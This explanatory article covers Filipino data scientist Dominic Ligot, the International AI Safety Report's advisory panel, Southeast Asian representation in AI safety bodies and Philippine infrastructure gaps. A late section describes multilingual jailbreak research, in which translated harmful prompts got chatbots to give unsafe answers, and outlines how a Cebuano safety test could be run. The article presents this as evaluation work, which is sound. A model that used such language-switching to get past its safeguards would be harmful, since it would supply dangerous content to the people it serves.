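# Dominic Ligot on the Global South in international AI safety discussions

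## Ligot, the International AI Safety Report and the panel he joined

Dominic "Doc" Ligot is a Filipino data scientist and entrepreneur who represented the Philippines on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report. The report is a recurring scientific review of general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of tasks and includes the large language models behind chatbots. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and the panel advises him.

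The Philippines belongs to the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Some authors call these countries the "Global Majority". In columns, interviews and press remarks, Ligot has given his views on who takes part in AI safety discussions, what countries like his own lack, and which risks matter there. The weight of his views depends partly on what his role on the panel involved and partly on how he earns his living.

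### Career and business interests

Ligot started in banking, where he worked on risk analytics, the use of data to estimate possible losses. In *Doc Ligot on AI, Impact, and Why the Philippines Needs 1 Million*, an interview of 4 August 2025, Ligot (2025) traced his change of direction to a typhoon season when he was tracking social media reports in real time and came to see them as a cry for help. He later founded CirroLytix, a company that applies data science to problems in health, human rights and disinformation. One of his best-received projects is AEDES, a platform that predicts dengue outbreaks from search trends, climate data and satellite images.

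In 2019 he and others started Data Ethics PH, which he now calls Data and AI Ethics PH. It is an online community for discussing privacy, AI-driven discrimination, liability and data ownership, according to PyCon APAC's *Dominic Ligot* (2025), a speaker biography from a programming conference. He also helped lead Project SPARTA, a nationwide data science education programme.

His other posts are in industry. The IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP) represents the country's outsourcing companies, whose call centres and back offices are a major employer. The acknowledgements of the Asian Productivity Organization's *AI in the Philippine Information Technology and Business Process Management Sector* (2025) list Ligot as IBPAP's "Head of AI and Research". Trade reporters have described him as the association's consultant or adviser, so his position may have changed.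 He also chairs AI ethics and safety at the Philippine AI Business Association, according to Global CIO Forum's undated profile, *Dominic Vincent Ligot*.

Ligot sells AI training and consulting. The Global CIO Forum profile describes CirroLytix as a training and consulting company, and the August 2025 interview ends by inviting readers to contact him for "guidance or training". In the same interview he set out his goal of one million Filipinos who can build, use or understand AI, a public aim that would also give him a very large market for what he sells.

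Ligot's work for the outsourcing industry is more relevant to his views on jobs and regulation. When the business leader Joey Concepcion warned about AI's effect on outsourcing, Ligot replied that AI called for "preparedness and adaptation", according to Outsource Accelerator's *Philippine tech advisor addresses AI misinterpretations*. Speaking for IBPAP about signs of stricter AI rules in India, he said, "The number two Philippines can swoop in to take the AI jobs," as reported in Outsource Accelerator's *India's strict AI regulation could boost Philippine IT sector*. In August 2025 he said two things keep him up at night: the misuse of AI, and governments regulating it so heavily that they kill innovation.

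Outsourcing firms gain if clients and workers think of AI as manageable, and they gain from light rules at home. This doesn't make Ligot wrong, but where his opinion matches his clients' interest, his word alone is weak evidence and his claims need support from other data. His ethics work is harder to classify. It began as a community forum for questions about bias and consent that, he says, few people were raising in 2019, but he now also holds an ethics post in a business association.

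### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

The report began with the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present agreed to support a shared review of the evidence on advanced AI, and the UK commissioned Bengio to lead it. The review was first called the "State of the Science" report. On 1 February 2024, Bengio and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a new name and a panel of 32 advisers in the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. One of their models was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

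Jocelle Batapa-Sigue's *DICT Philippines Participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that the Philippines had attended the Bletchley summit. Batapa-Sigue was then an undersecretary at the Philippine Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT). Attendance mattered because the UK drew the panel from the countries invited to Bletchley, so developing countries that were not invited had no seat on it.

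An interim report by 75 experts followed in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. The ministers there, including the DICT's secretary, Ivan John Uy, took note of it in their joint statement. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It had 96 contributors, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had joined the panel.

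Bengio and a partly new team of writers then issued two shorter updates, in October and November 2025. They released the second full edition, in which more than 100 experts took part, on 3 February 2026, ahead of the summit in New Delhi. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It omitted bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, and left such broader concerns to other assessments, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel.

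### How the advisory panel works

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the panel's principles and procedures. They applied to the interim report and the first full edition, the two publications for which Ligot was certainly a member. The process runs as follows:

1. Each country that attended Bletchley nominates its own representative. The rules set no qualifications for nominees.
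2. The panel advises the Chair on the report's scope. The Chair decides the scope and appoints the writers, along with a separate group of senior advisers.
3. The writers produce drafts. The panel meets at least twice for each report, with the Chair presiding, and gives feedback. The secretariat, which the UK provides, collates the comments and coordinates the edits.
4. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides.
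5. Members receive a near-final version. Anyone who still disagrees may have the differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

After publication, members also "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the UK government's membership notice, *International AI Safety Report*. Ligot's public comments on the report in the Philippines were therefore part of his role.

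Panel members can comment on anything in the drafts, but they cannot vote on the text or block it. The Chair has the final say on the report, including its wording. Members can insist only that their dissent be recorded, and the interim report contains a page headed "Differing views". Ordinary comments go to the secretariat, and the published text does not record who made them. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's role as "technical feedback only". Panel members, senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society all reviewed a consolidated draft, and the writers adopted their suggestions "where appropriate".

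*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists the panel and the writing group separately, though press accounts often blur the two. In the writing group, Daniel Privitera was lead writer and Sören Mindermann was scientific lead. Ligot was one of the 33 panel members. Most of the others came from ministries, public agencies, universities or research institutes. He was one of the few listed with a company, along with the Japanese member from Sony and the Mexican member from LobsterTel.

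Some of the confusion came from the organisers. In February 2024 Bengio said that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing", a bigger role than the rules published that day gave them. A year later *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a notice from Bengio's research institute, Mila, described all 96 experts as nominees of governments and international bodies, although only the panel's members were. Ligot can fairly be called a "contributor", the report's term for everyone involved, but not an "author".

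### Nomination and term

The DICT nominated Ligot, according to Jocelle Batapa-Sigue's *Strengthening AI Governance and Ethics in the Philippines* (2025), a post on her own website. She gives no date for the nomination, but the interim report of May 2024 lists "Dominic Ligot, CirroLytix" among the panel's members. He had probably joined by 1 February 2024, when the UK presented a full panel of 32 members.

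The panel's membership notice, which the UK government updated on 4 July 2025, no longer lists Ligot, and its entry for the Philippines reads "Awaiting nomination". The notice gives no reason. The panel's rules call for a review of membership after each summit, and the Paris summit had taken place in February. The DICT's leadership had also changed. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue's *AI Governance with Purpose* (2025), which she posted at the end of August, refers to Uy as the former secretary and mentions her own resignation. A membership review, the change at the DICT or a decision by Ligot himself could explain the vacancy.

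Australia's seat was vacant on the same date. Its government later filled it with Liming Zhu of the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The Philippines evidently filled its seat too, because the 2026 edition lists it among the countries that nominated a member. The United States, which still had a representative in July 2025, is missing from that list. The edition names only countries and organisations, so the Philippine nominee may have been Ligot again or someone new. The Global CIO Forum profile calls him a panel member in the present tense but is undated, so he can be confirmed as the Philippine member only for the first report.

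### The Philippine government's account of his contribution

What Ligot did on the panel is known mainly from the department that sent him. In her post of 19 February 2025, Batapa-Sigue wrote that the DICT "played a key role in the report's development" through its nominee. She credited Ligot with pressing for a balance between AI's benefits and its dangers, and she named three subjects on which the Philippines had concentrated:

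- the risk that automation poses to employment in developing economies
- the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research and development
- the use of AI to make fake content, a particular worry in a country so active on social media

A second DICT text from the same month, which Jocelle Batapa-Sigue (2025) also posted, called his participation a sign of the country's growing influence in AI policy. It quotes Ligot on several points, including the need to consider positionality (how a person's background shapes what they notice) when choosing a policy team. He also said that AI needs "a soft and domain-specific approach to regulation", meaning light rules that differ from one field to another. That was his own opinion, and the International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations.

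The department had reason to present the nomination as a success, because it was arguing at the time that AI governance in the Philippines should be the DICT's responsibility and not be spread over several agencies. Batapa-Sigue makes that case a few paragraphs before praising Ligot in the same post. "A key role" is also a generous description of being one of 33 advisers who could comment but not decide.

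The reports neither confirm nor refute her account. All three subjects have chapters in the January 2025 edition, but they already had chapters in the interim version, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Ligot could still have had a part in their inclusion, since Bengio thanked the panel in his foreword for helping to shape the scope at the start. But jobs, fake content and the research gap were already common topics in AI policy, and the writers may well have covered them without Ligot's prompting. The 2026 edition kept separate chapters on labour markets and AI-generated content but dropped the one on the research gap between countries, the only subject of the three that is specifically about the Global South's position.

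## Southeast Asia's place in international AI safety bodies

In February 2025, just after the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out, Ligot argued that anyone putting together an AI policy team must "seriously consider positionality". He said a team that does not deal with its members' biases risks writing "policies that reinforce existing inequalities rather than solving them". He also said that policymakers and scientists find it hard to work together because policymakers reason from principles and guidelines, while scientists rely on data and experiments.

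Ligot does not appear to have published a fuller version of this argument. In *Behind the Scenes of AI Regulation*, a column about domestic regulation, Ligot (2026) wrote that AI systems should "understand our language" but did not discuss seats in international bodies.

### From positionality to a seat

The argument of February 2025 has three steps:

1. People's background and place in society shape what they notice and judge important.
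2. If a policy team ignores this, nobody corrects its members' biases, and its rules may reinforce existing inequalities.
3. Whoever picks the team should therefore weigh where its members stand in society.

The first step is the definition of "positionality", and Ligot stated the other two. None of the three is about countries, so the argument would apply equally to a committee in Manila made up entirely of bankers and software executives.

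The conclusion that developing countries must take part depends on the further premise that people from those countries know things about AI's effects that the rest of the team does not know and could not learn by reading, hiring or consulting. It also depends on the assumption that the person a government sends will bring that knowledge, which is far from certain. Governments tend to nominate officials, professors and executives, whose working lives may be more like those of their counterparts in London than like that of a call-centre agent in Cebu.

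Ligot's remark about policymakers and scientists concerns a difference in profession, which choosing members from many countries does not address. A panel could have members from 30 countries and still consist only of computer scientists.

### Which countries take part

Southeast Asia has 11 countries and more than 700 million people. Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025), in *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, argue that the United States, China and Europe dominate AI safety discussions and leave the region underrepresented. The table shows where its countries have taken part.

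| Body or event | Southeast Asian participants |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore |
| Seoul summit, ministers' statement, 2024 | Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore |
| Paris summit, 2025 | At least the Philippines |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | At least Malaysia and Singapore |
| Expert Advisory Panel, 2026 edition | Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore (of 29 countries) |
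| International network of AI safety institutes | Singapore |
| UN scientific panel | Philippines and Singapore (one member each, of 40) |

The Philippines, Singapore and Indonesia hold most of Southeast Asia's places in these bodies, largely because the UK filled the advisory panel from the countries it had invited to the Bletchley summit. Before the summit, the UK government's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador* named the DICT as the Philippine representative. Singapore chaired a session there, while Thailand and Vietnam were absent, according to *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025), a Brookings Institution commentary. In July 2025, when the Philippine seat was vacant, the panel advising Bengio had two listed members from Southeast Asia, Hammam Riza of Indonesia and Denise Wong of Singapore.

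The ministers' statement from Seoul lists Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines, so *Missing SEA(t)*, a student article in Glimpse from the Globe, is wrong to state that Singapore sent the only Southeast Asian delegation. The error may come from the separate leaders' session, where Singapore was the only country from the region. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue records Philippine participation in Paris. In New Delhi, ministers from Singapore and Malaysia joined a session on how countries without frontier AI companies can act on safety, which Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises.

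AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Singapore's is the only one from Southeast Asia in the international network of these institutes. At an event in New Delhi, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called his country the network's only member from the Global South. That is true only if the Global South excludes Singapore, which is a rich country.

The UN panel is newer and broader. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and asked it for an annual report, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 members and the Assembly appointed them for three years from 12 February 2026. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, the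 Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The other Southeast Asian member is Leslie Teo, who leads development of a language model for the region at AI Singapore.

Southeast Asia is not badly represented for its population. It has about 9% of the world's people and accounts for 3 of the 29 countries (10%) on the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. Its share of the UN panel is lower, at 5%, though one of its two members is co-chair. The complaint of underrepresentation is much stronger for the eight Southeast Asian countries with no seat on the advisory panel. It is also stronger for the 2026 writing team. All the institutions that Bengio and colleagues list for that team are in North America or Europe, except Concordia AI in Beijing.

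Members of the UN panel do not always work in the countries they come from, however. Nearly half come from developing countries, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists those from Senegal, Iran, Egypt and Nigeria at Princeton, Carnegie Mellon, ETH Zürich and Dalhousie University. They may well know things that colleagues born in Europe do not, but counting members by country cannot establish whether they can speak for people now living with AI in Dakar or Lagos.

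### Wide forums or small ones

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sumaya Nur Adan wrote *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* for the research organisation GovAI. She favours inclusion but presents the case for small forums fairly. Large, varied groups can prolong or derail talks that are already difficult. The few countries that host the companies building the most advanced models could remove much of the global risk by themselves. Their rules may then spread, as happened when other countries copied the European Union's data protection law, and when a minimum corporate tax that began in talks among OECD and G20 members grew to include more than 130 countries.

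The hardest argument to answer is that only those who build the models need to agree, but it would exclude most of Europe as well as the Philippines. Thigo said in New Delhi that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies".

Adan's main reply is that the number of builders will grow. As AI gets cheaper and know-how spreads, more countries will have dangerous capabilities. If just one of them fails to stop the publication of software that helps design biological weapons, the whole world is exposed. Any agreement will therefore eventually have to include more countries, and she expects those that took part in the early talks to be more willing to commit. Countries left out may also join a rival group, such as one led by China. Encode Justice (2025), a youth advocacy group, makes the related point that companies could move to wherever the rules are weakest.

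Defenders of small forums can accept all this and still say that expansion can wait. Adan argues against waiting by citing two failed agreements, one on investment and one on counterfeit goods, which she thinks faltered because rich countries had shut others out. These are weak examples because opposition within the rich world did much of the damage. France abandoned the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting agreement in 2012. The company tax shows that a small group can sometimes expand successfully, but the historical evidence doesn't settle whether expansion can wait.

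Ee and Kraprayoon appeal more directly to the interests of rich countries. Prompts in less common languages can get past a model's safeguards, so anyone in the world can exploit a weakness in Thai by writing prompts in Thai. Organised criminals run scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, with victims far beyond the region. Americans lost an estimated $3.5 billion to these centres in 2023. Estimating how much AI would help such groups requires knowing how they operate, and much of that knowledge is local.

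This is a good argument for working with Southeast Asian experts, but a weaker one for giving their governments seats. An AI company could hire Thai speakers to test its safeguards without Thailand attending a summit. Ee and Kraprayoon mostly propose technical cooperation, including joint evaluations, safety tests in local languages and researcher exchanges. Singapore's institute had already joined its American and British counterparts in a pilot test of models in November 2024.

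Hired experts cannot give a country's consent, though. Adan argues that it is wrong to leave most countries out of decisions that will affect them deeply, and this objection would stand even if the builders already had all the expertise they needed. The opposing argument is that a quick agreement to prevent a catastrophe would also protect the countries that had no say in it. This is a serious argument when the danger is urgent and shared, but it is much less convincing for rules that distribute burdens and benefits unevenly, such as limits on who may obtain a technology. Adan herself accepts that great powers sometimes need to talk among themselves.

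The UN panel has since provided some evidence on speed. Its members come from 37 countries, and they wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half. According to a United Nations transcript of the launch in July 2026, Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. She also said that agreement among so many people pulls a text towards the centre, and described the findings as "the minimum we all agree on". A broad group can therefore assess evidence quickly, though perhaps less boldly. But the panel makes no recommendations. Governments discuss what to do in a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met that month, and the panel's pace is weak evidence of how fast they could agree on obligations.

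That division of labour also bears on Ligot's remark that policymakers and scientists struggle to collaborate, since the UN has placed the two groups in separate forums. Bengio defended the arrangement at the launch, saying that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence.

### Whether members change the text

If a seat on a body gives a country influence, some of that influence should show in what the body publishes. The two full editions of the International AI Safety Report allow a rough test of this, because almost the same countries had seats on the advisory panel for both.

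The 2026 edition covers the global AI divide in less depth than the 2025 edition did. The 2025 edition counted the research gap between countries among its "systemic" risks, according to SAMENA Trends (2025), a telecoms industry magazine. The 2026 edition dropped the chapter on that gap and lists only labour markets and human autonomy as systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues still report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the figure is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, raised fair access to compute and data in a foreword, which is separate from the writers' own assessment.

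Neither edition has a chapter on languages other than English. Bias, one of the subjects cut in 2026, would have been a natural place to discuss how well models serve people who speak other languages. The 2026 edition does include a point about adapting safety evaluations to different cultures and norms. *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026) records that Lee Tiedrich, one of the edition's senior advisers, said in New Delhi that Bengio had highlighted this point.

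Seats for Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and others were therefore not enough to keep the chapter that dealt most directly with their position. This does not prove that their nominees had no influence, because members' comments are private and some may have supported the narrower scope, which Bengio says followed "extensive consultation". The Philippines was also poorly placed to object, since its seat was empty in July 2025, when the planning phase for the new edition ended. No source ties Ligot to any of these changes.

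Hosting a summit seems to have brought more influence than a seat on the panel. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series held in the Global South. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) treats it as proof that developing countries' concerns can be central to the agenda, after earlier events had sidelined them. The South Centre is an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, so its approval is unsurprising, but the summit also had a concrete result. Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's AI programme said that leading AI companies had agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of performance in many languages. India could choose the topics as host and is also an enormous market, so Laos or Cambodia could not expect the same response.

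Ligot's positionality argument is more plausible for the choice of questions than for the reading of results. Ressa said that the UN panel's scientists, who came from every region, looked at the same evidence "and arrived at the same place". This suggests that background makes little difference to how scientists read evidence, which weakens the case that it matters who is on the panel. However, people who agree about the evidence in front of them can still differ over which evidence to look for. Ressa used part of her opening statement to describe how lies spread online in the Philippines and what they had done to her own reputation, a subject that a computer scientist from Montreal would be less likely to start with.

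### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Some researchers have decided to choose their own research questions. On 20 February 2026, five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). The founders are Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group; the responsible AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras; the Global Center for AI Governance; ITS Rio in Brazil; and the International Innovation Corps. None of the founders is Southeast Asian, although organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America have joined.

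Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued at the launch that many developing countries are unlikely to have their own AI safety institutes soon. She said civil society groups can find problems that laboratory tests miss because they work close to the clinics, schools and offices that are adopting AI. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from maternal health. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates as "thrown away water", and a system that interprets it literally could miss an emergency.

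The network announced five projects for its first year:

- tests of how well models perform in many languages
- a classification of AI harms related to gender, as a basis for a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs in the Global South
- an assessment of whether AI tools for health information meet the needs of doctors

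It has since added plans for a publication comparable to Bengio's. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), a newsletter from May, announced a Global South AI Safety Report on how people build, use and maintain AI systems in these countries and what goes wrong. The report will also examine where existing safety frameworks fall short. Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate chair the project and aim to publish before the next AI summit, in Switzerland in 2027. Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, is also on the UN panel.

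A separate body can decide what its report covers, and nobody in London or Montreal can cut a chapter. Getting powerful readers to act on the report will be harder, because the new network lacks the standing of the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned and receive at their summits. The network's founders still contribute to the older bodies. Digital Futures Lab reviewed a draft of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and the network has sent the UN's Global Dialogue a submission asking for local safety infrastructure and independent evaluators.

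Money and staff for all this are limited. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre and sits on the UN panel, said at the launch that other AI safety networks were starting up at the same time, including in Africa and China, and urged them to coordinate instead of competing. A July 2026 report from Fudan University in Shanghai doubts that membership is the right goal. It argues that inclusion depends on "not seats at the table but capability provision", meaning that a developing country gains little from signing a declaration if it cannot evaluate the models it buys.

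## Gaps in compute, data and expertise

Ligot has written more about what the Philippines lacks at home than about its seats in international bodies. His broadest account is the Inquirer op-ed *Stepping stones to better AI regulation in PH*. The online copy is undated, but he probably wrote it around the middle of 2024, since he mentions that the trade department had "recently launched" an updated national AI roadmap, which Fulcrum's *Philippine AI Governance* dates to that year.

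### The four-part framework

The op-ed proposes a "4E framework" for AI policy:

- Education means mass training in schools, universities and community centres. Ligot's models are Finland's plan to train 1% of its citizens in AI and Dubai's plan for a million prompt engineers.
- Engineering covers data centres, energy, carefully chosen training data, and checks that a model's behaviour does not drift over time.
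- Enforcement combines rewards for responsible research with penalties for misuse.
- Ethics covers accuracy, accountability, transparency, fairness and human judgment in AI decisions.

Ligot thought that Congress and the ministries were concentrating on enforcement and neglecting the other three.

Under engineering, he also called for wider access to hardware and software. He argued that advanced tools should reach more researchers and institutions, "not just those with significant financial backing", because otherwise power over AI would become concentrated. He did not say who should pay. Software has become easier to get because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba now publish capable models that anyone can download, though running the largest ones still takes expensive chips.

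### Power, data centres and connectivity

By the end of 2025, Ligot was putting hardware first. In his 3 December column, *Skills alone won't bring AI to the Philippines. We need power*, Ligot (2025) argued that a country that trains thousands of AI engineers without giving them computers to work on is training them for someone else's economy. This argument runs somewhat against his own interest, since he sells AI training.

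Ligot named three needs: cheap and reliable electricity, local data centres with powerful computers, and better connections, including fibre, 5G and spare undersea cables. He focused mostly on electricity, putting the Philippine price at about $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, against $0.10 to $0.12 in Malaysia and Indonesia and $0.09 in Vietnam. At those prices, a rack of AI servers that draws 100 kilowatts all year would cost about $175,000 to power in the Philippines and $88,000 to $105,000 in Malaysia. The difference is large, although the chips in such a rack can cost millions. Singapore's electricity is even more expensive, and Ligot attributed the country's success as a data-centre hub to its reliable grid, good connections and clear rules.

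Companies that run or supply data centres describe similar obstacles. The data-centre operator Equinix listed power supply, waits for grid connections and domestic connectivity as the main bottlenecks (Newsbytes.PH, *PH needs more than data centers to support AI growth, says Equinix*, 2026). Eaton, which sells power equipment, said that the cost and reliability of electricity shape investors' decisions (Lelis, *Philippine's data center push faces power reality check*, 2026). Both firms would profit from more spending on infrastructure, but the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which has no such commercial interest, also reports poor connectivity. Its representative in the Philippines wrote that 67% of people there use the internet and that broadband costs 11% of national income per head, nearly double the Southeast Asian average (Bahuet, *Turning AI into a Force for Competitiveness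 in the Philippines*, 2026).

Bahuet also covers data, which Ligot has written less about. Much of the information that could improve public services sits in separate systems that cannot share it, and "data deserts" leave some communities and languages invisible to AI.

Ligot also claims in his column that engineers who rent compute from abroad pay more and weaken the country's control over its data. The claim about cost is doubtful given his own figures. If electricity costs twice as much in the Philippines as in Malaysia, a Malaysian data centre should be able to charge less for computing time. Renting can still cost more than owning for a university that would keep its own machines busy all year, but Ligot did not make that comparison.

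Ligot's argument about control is stronger, because records on a server in Singapore are subject to Singapore's laws. Moving the server to Manila would solve only part of the problem, because control also depends on who owns the data centre. The operators he wants to attract include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and American law can require them to hand over data they store in other countries.

### What the rankings measure

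In *The Philippines at an AI Crossroads*, Ligot (2025) noted that the Descartes Institute had ranked the country 82nd of 124 for AI readiness, and that the consultancy Oxford Insights had ranked its government 65th of 193. Yet a survey found that 86% of Filipino knowledge workers already used AI, compared with 75% worldwide. He concluded that AI was spreading from the bottom up, as people adopted it without waiting for the state.

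The figures were old by then. Ligot had already used all of them in GMA News' *The Philippines and AI*, an undated article that seems to be from 2024. The 65th place comes from Oxford Insights' 2023 edition, according to *Buzzword Board Government AI Readiness Index*, a page from PIDS, the Philippine government's development research institute. BusinessWorld's *How the Philippines compares in government AI readiness* shows that the country had fallen from 54th of 181 a year earlier. But by September 2025 Oxford Insights had published a newer edition, in which the Philippines had risen to 56th.

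The Descartes ranking is harder to assess because Ligot gave neither its year nor its method. He read the score of "a flat zero" for digital skills as a sign of major obstacles and did not question the number. A country with a large outsourcing industry has some digital skills. The zero may mean that the country scored lowest, since many indices rescale each indicator so that the lowest country gets zero, or that data were missing, which other indices enter as zero.

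The survey result comes from Microsoft and LinkedIn, which in early 2024 asked 31,000 people in 31 countries whether they used AI at work. Both companies sell AI products. More importantly, the survey covered only knowledge workers and left out the farmers, drivers and market traders who make up much of the Philippine workforce. The result can't be generalized to all Filipinos, a third of whom are not online. Ligot also cites the Philippines ranking first for AI-related searches and fourth for visits to AI sites as signs of enthusiasm, but these rankings measure curiosity more than skilled use.

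More recent rankings disagree widely about the Philippines:

| Index | What it rates | Philippine place |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights, 2025 edition | How far a government can use AI to benefit the public | 49th of 195 |
| Global AI Index, as cited in September 2025 | Investment, innovation and implementation in AI | 67th of 83 |
| Capital Economics, February 2026 | A country's ability to capitalise on AI | 43rd of 47 |

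The first result, reported by Cruz (2025) in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, looks like a strong recovery from 65th, but Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) explain in the Oxford Insights report that they changed what the index measures. Earlier editions rated how ready a government was to use AI in public services, and the new one also covers the wider economy and society. They also replaced the December 2025 version in January with a revised one in which the Philippines apparently rose to 43rd, so small movements in this index mean little.

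Its separate scores are more useful. In the December version, the Philippines scored 84.5 out of 100 for policy capacity and 70.8 for governance, but only 48.1 for AI infrastructure and 42.5 for "development and diffusion", which covers the AI industry and its skilled workers. Ligot told Cruz that the biggest weaknesses were infrastructure and the public sector's adoption of AI. He was right about infrastructure, but public-sector adoption scored 69.2, and the lowest score was for the industry and its workforce.

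The Philippines does badly in the other two indices, which give much less weight to strategies and rules. *AI, Law, and Governance* (Tupaz, 2025), a lawyer's presentation in Manila, cites a Global AI Index score of 5.9 out of 100, the lowest of Southeast Asia's six largest economies. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines ranks near bottom globally in AI readiness* (2026) reports a Capital Economics score of 21 out of 100. These newer figures support Ligot's view that the country is better at planning for AI than at building it.

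The government has been more optimistic. In an interview, the technology secretary, Henry Aguda, placed the Philippines first or second in Southeast Asia for areas including AI policy and skills, but conceded that infrastructure lagged. A former assistant secretary, Allan Cabanlong, asked him to name the study behind the claim, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Ex-DICT asec. questions Aguda's claim on PH AI ranking in Asean* (2026). Oxford Insights' December 2025 list ranked Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia above the Philippines overall.

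### Testing a model's safeguards in Cebuano

Neither of Ligot's 2025 columns covers safety testing, where the same shortages of compute, data and expertise have different effects. One safety test checks whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests as reliably in less common languages as in English.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues showed how to measure this in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). They had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine other languages, including Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese. They sent every version to ChatGPT and GPT-4, machine-translated the answers into English, and used GPT-4 to sort them into safe, unsafe and invalid. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 2 of the English prompts, 25 of the Vietnamese, 27 of the Javanese and 57 of the Thai. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 3 of the English prompts, 16 of the Thai and 36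 of the Javanese. Both models are long out of date, so these rates do not describe current ones, but the design is still a useful template.

A team in Cebu could repeat the test in Cebuano, which more than 20 million people speak. It would need four things:

1. Prompts. At ten minutes to translate each one and five to check it, 315 prompts take about 79 hours. The team should also write new ones, because a request about stealing American social security numbers is less relevant in Cebu than one about emptying a GCash mobile wallet.
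2. Access to the model. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but a company may suspend an account that sends hundreds of harmful requests, so the team needs permission. Testing a model before its release requires the company's cooperation.
3. Compute. The company's own servers do the work, and 315 answers cost a few dollars, or perhaps tens of dollars if the model reasons at length.
4. Graders. Two native speakers who each spend three minutes on every answer need about 32 hours in total.

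The whole test would take one person about three working weeks, and compute would be the smallest expense. Human graders are the hardest part to replace with software. In 2025 Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint exercise that used more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Malay but no Philippine language. The institutes compared automatic grading with human grading and found that automatic grading was more reliable in some languages than in others.

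Tagalog, the basis of the national language, Filipino, has since received some attention. Tasawong and colleagues included it in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a set of 21,640 hand-checked examples in eight languages. The set, which does not cover Cebuano, tests filters that screen for harmful requests and answers.

Ligot's argument for national infrastructure therefore applies only weakly to this kind of safety work. A Philippine testing team could start without a new data centre if somebody paid its staff and AI companies gave it access to their models. Some work, such as retraining an open model to refuse harmful requests in Cebuano, needs powerful chips, but a team could rent them for the weeks it needed them.

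Access may be a harder problem than electricity. Tupaz describes the Philippines as an importer and consumer of AI that has little bargaining power because it mostly lacks direct contracts with the companies that develop it, and more electricity would not change that.

### Sovereign AI and managed dependence

Governments that want to control the compute, data and models behind their AI services often call this goal "sovereign AI". *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and a Brussels think tank, concludes that almost no country can achieve complete control. AI depends on minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and skilled people, and a few countries or companies dominate several of these. A government that tries to own everything may end up with expensive facilities that nobody uses.

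The Brookings report recommends "managed interdependence" instead. A government first maps which foreign suppliers it relies on at each layer. It then fixes the weaknesses it can afford to fix, buys from several suppliers, and insists on technical standards that let it switch between them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are among these foreign suppliers, donate to Brookings. The report states that donations did not influence its findings. Its argument about cost also holds up independently, since the Philippine science department plans to spend 2.6 billion pesos (roughly $45 million) on AI projects through 2028, while a single Google data centre in Malaysia is a $2 billion project.

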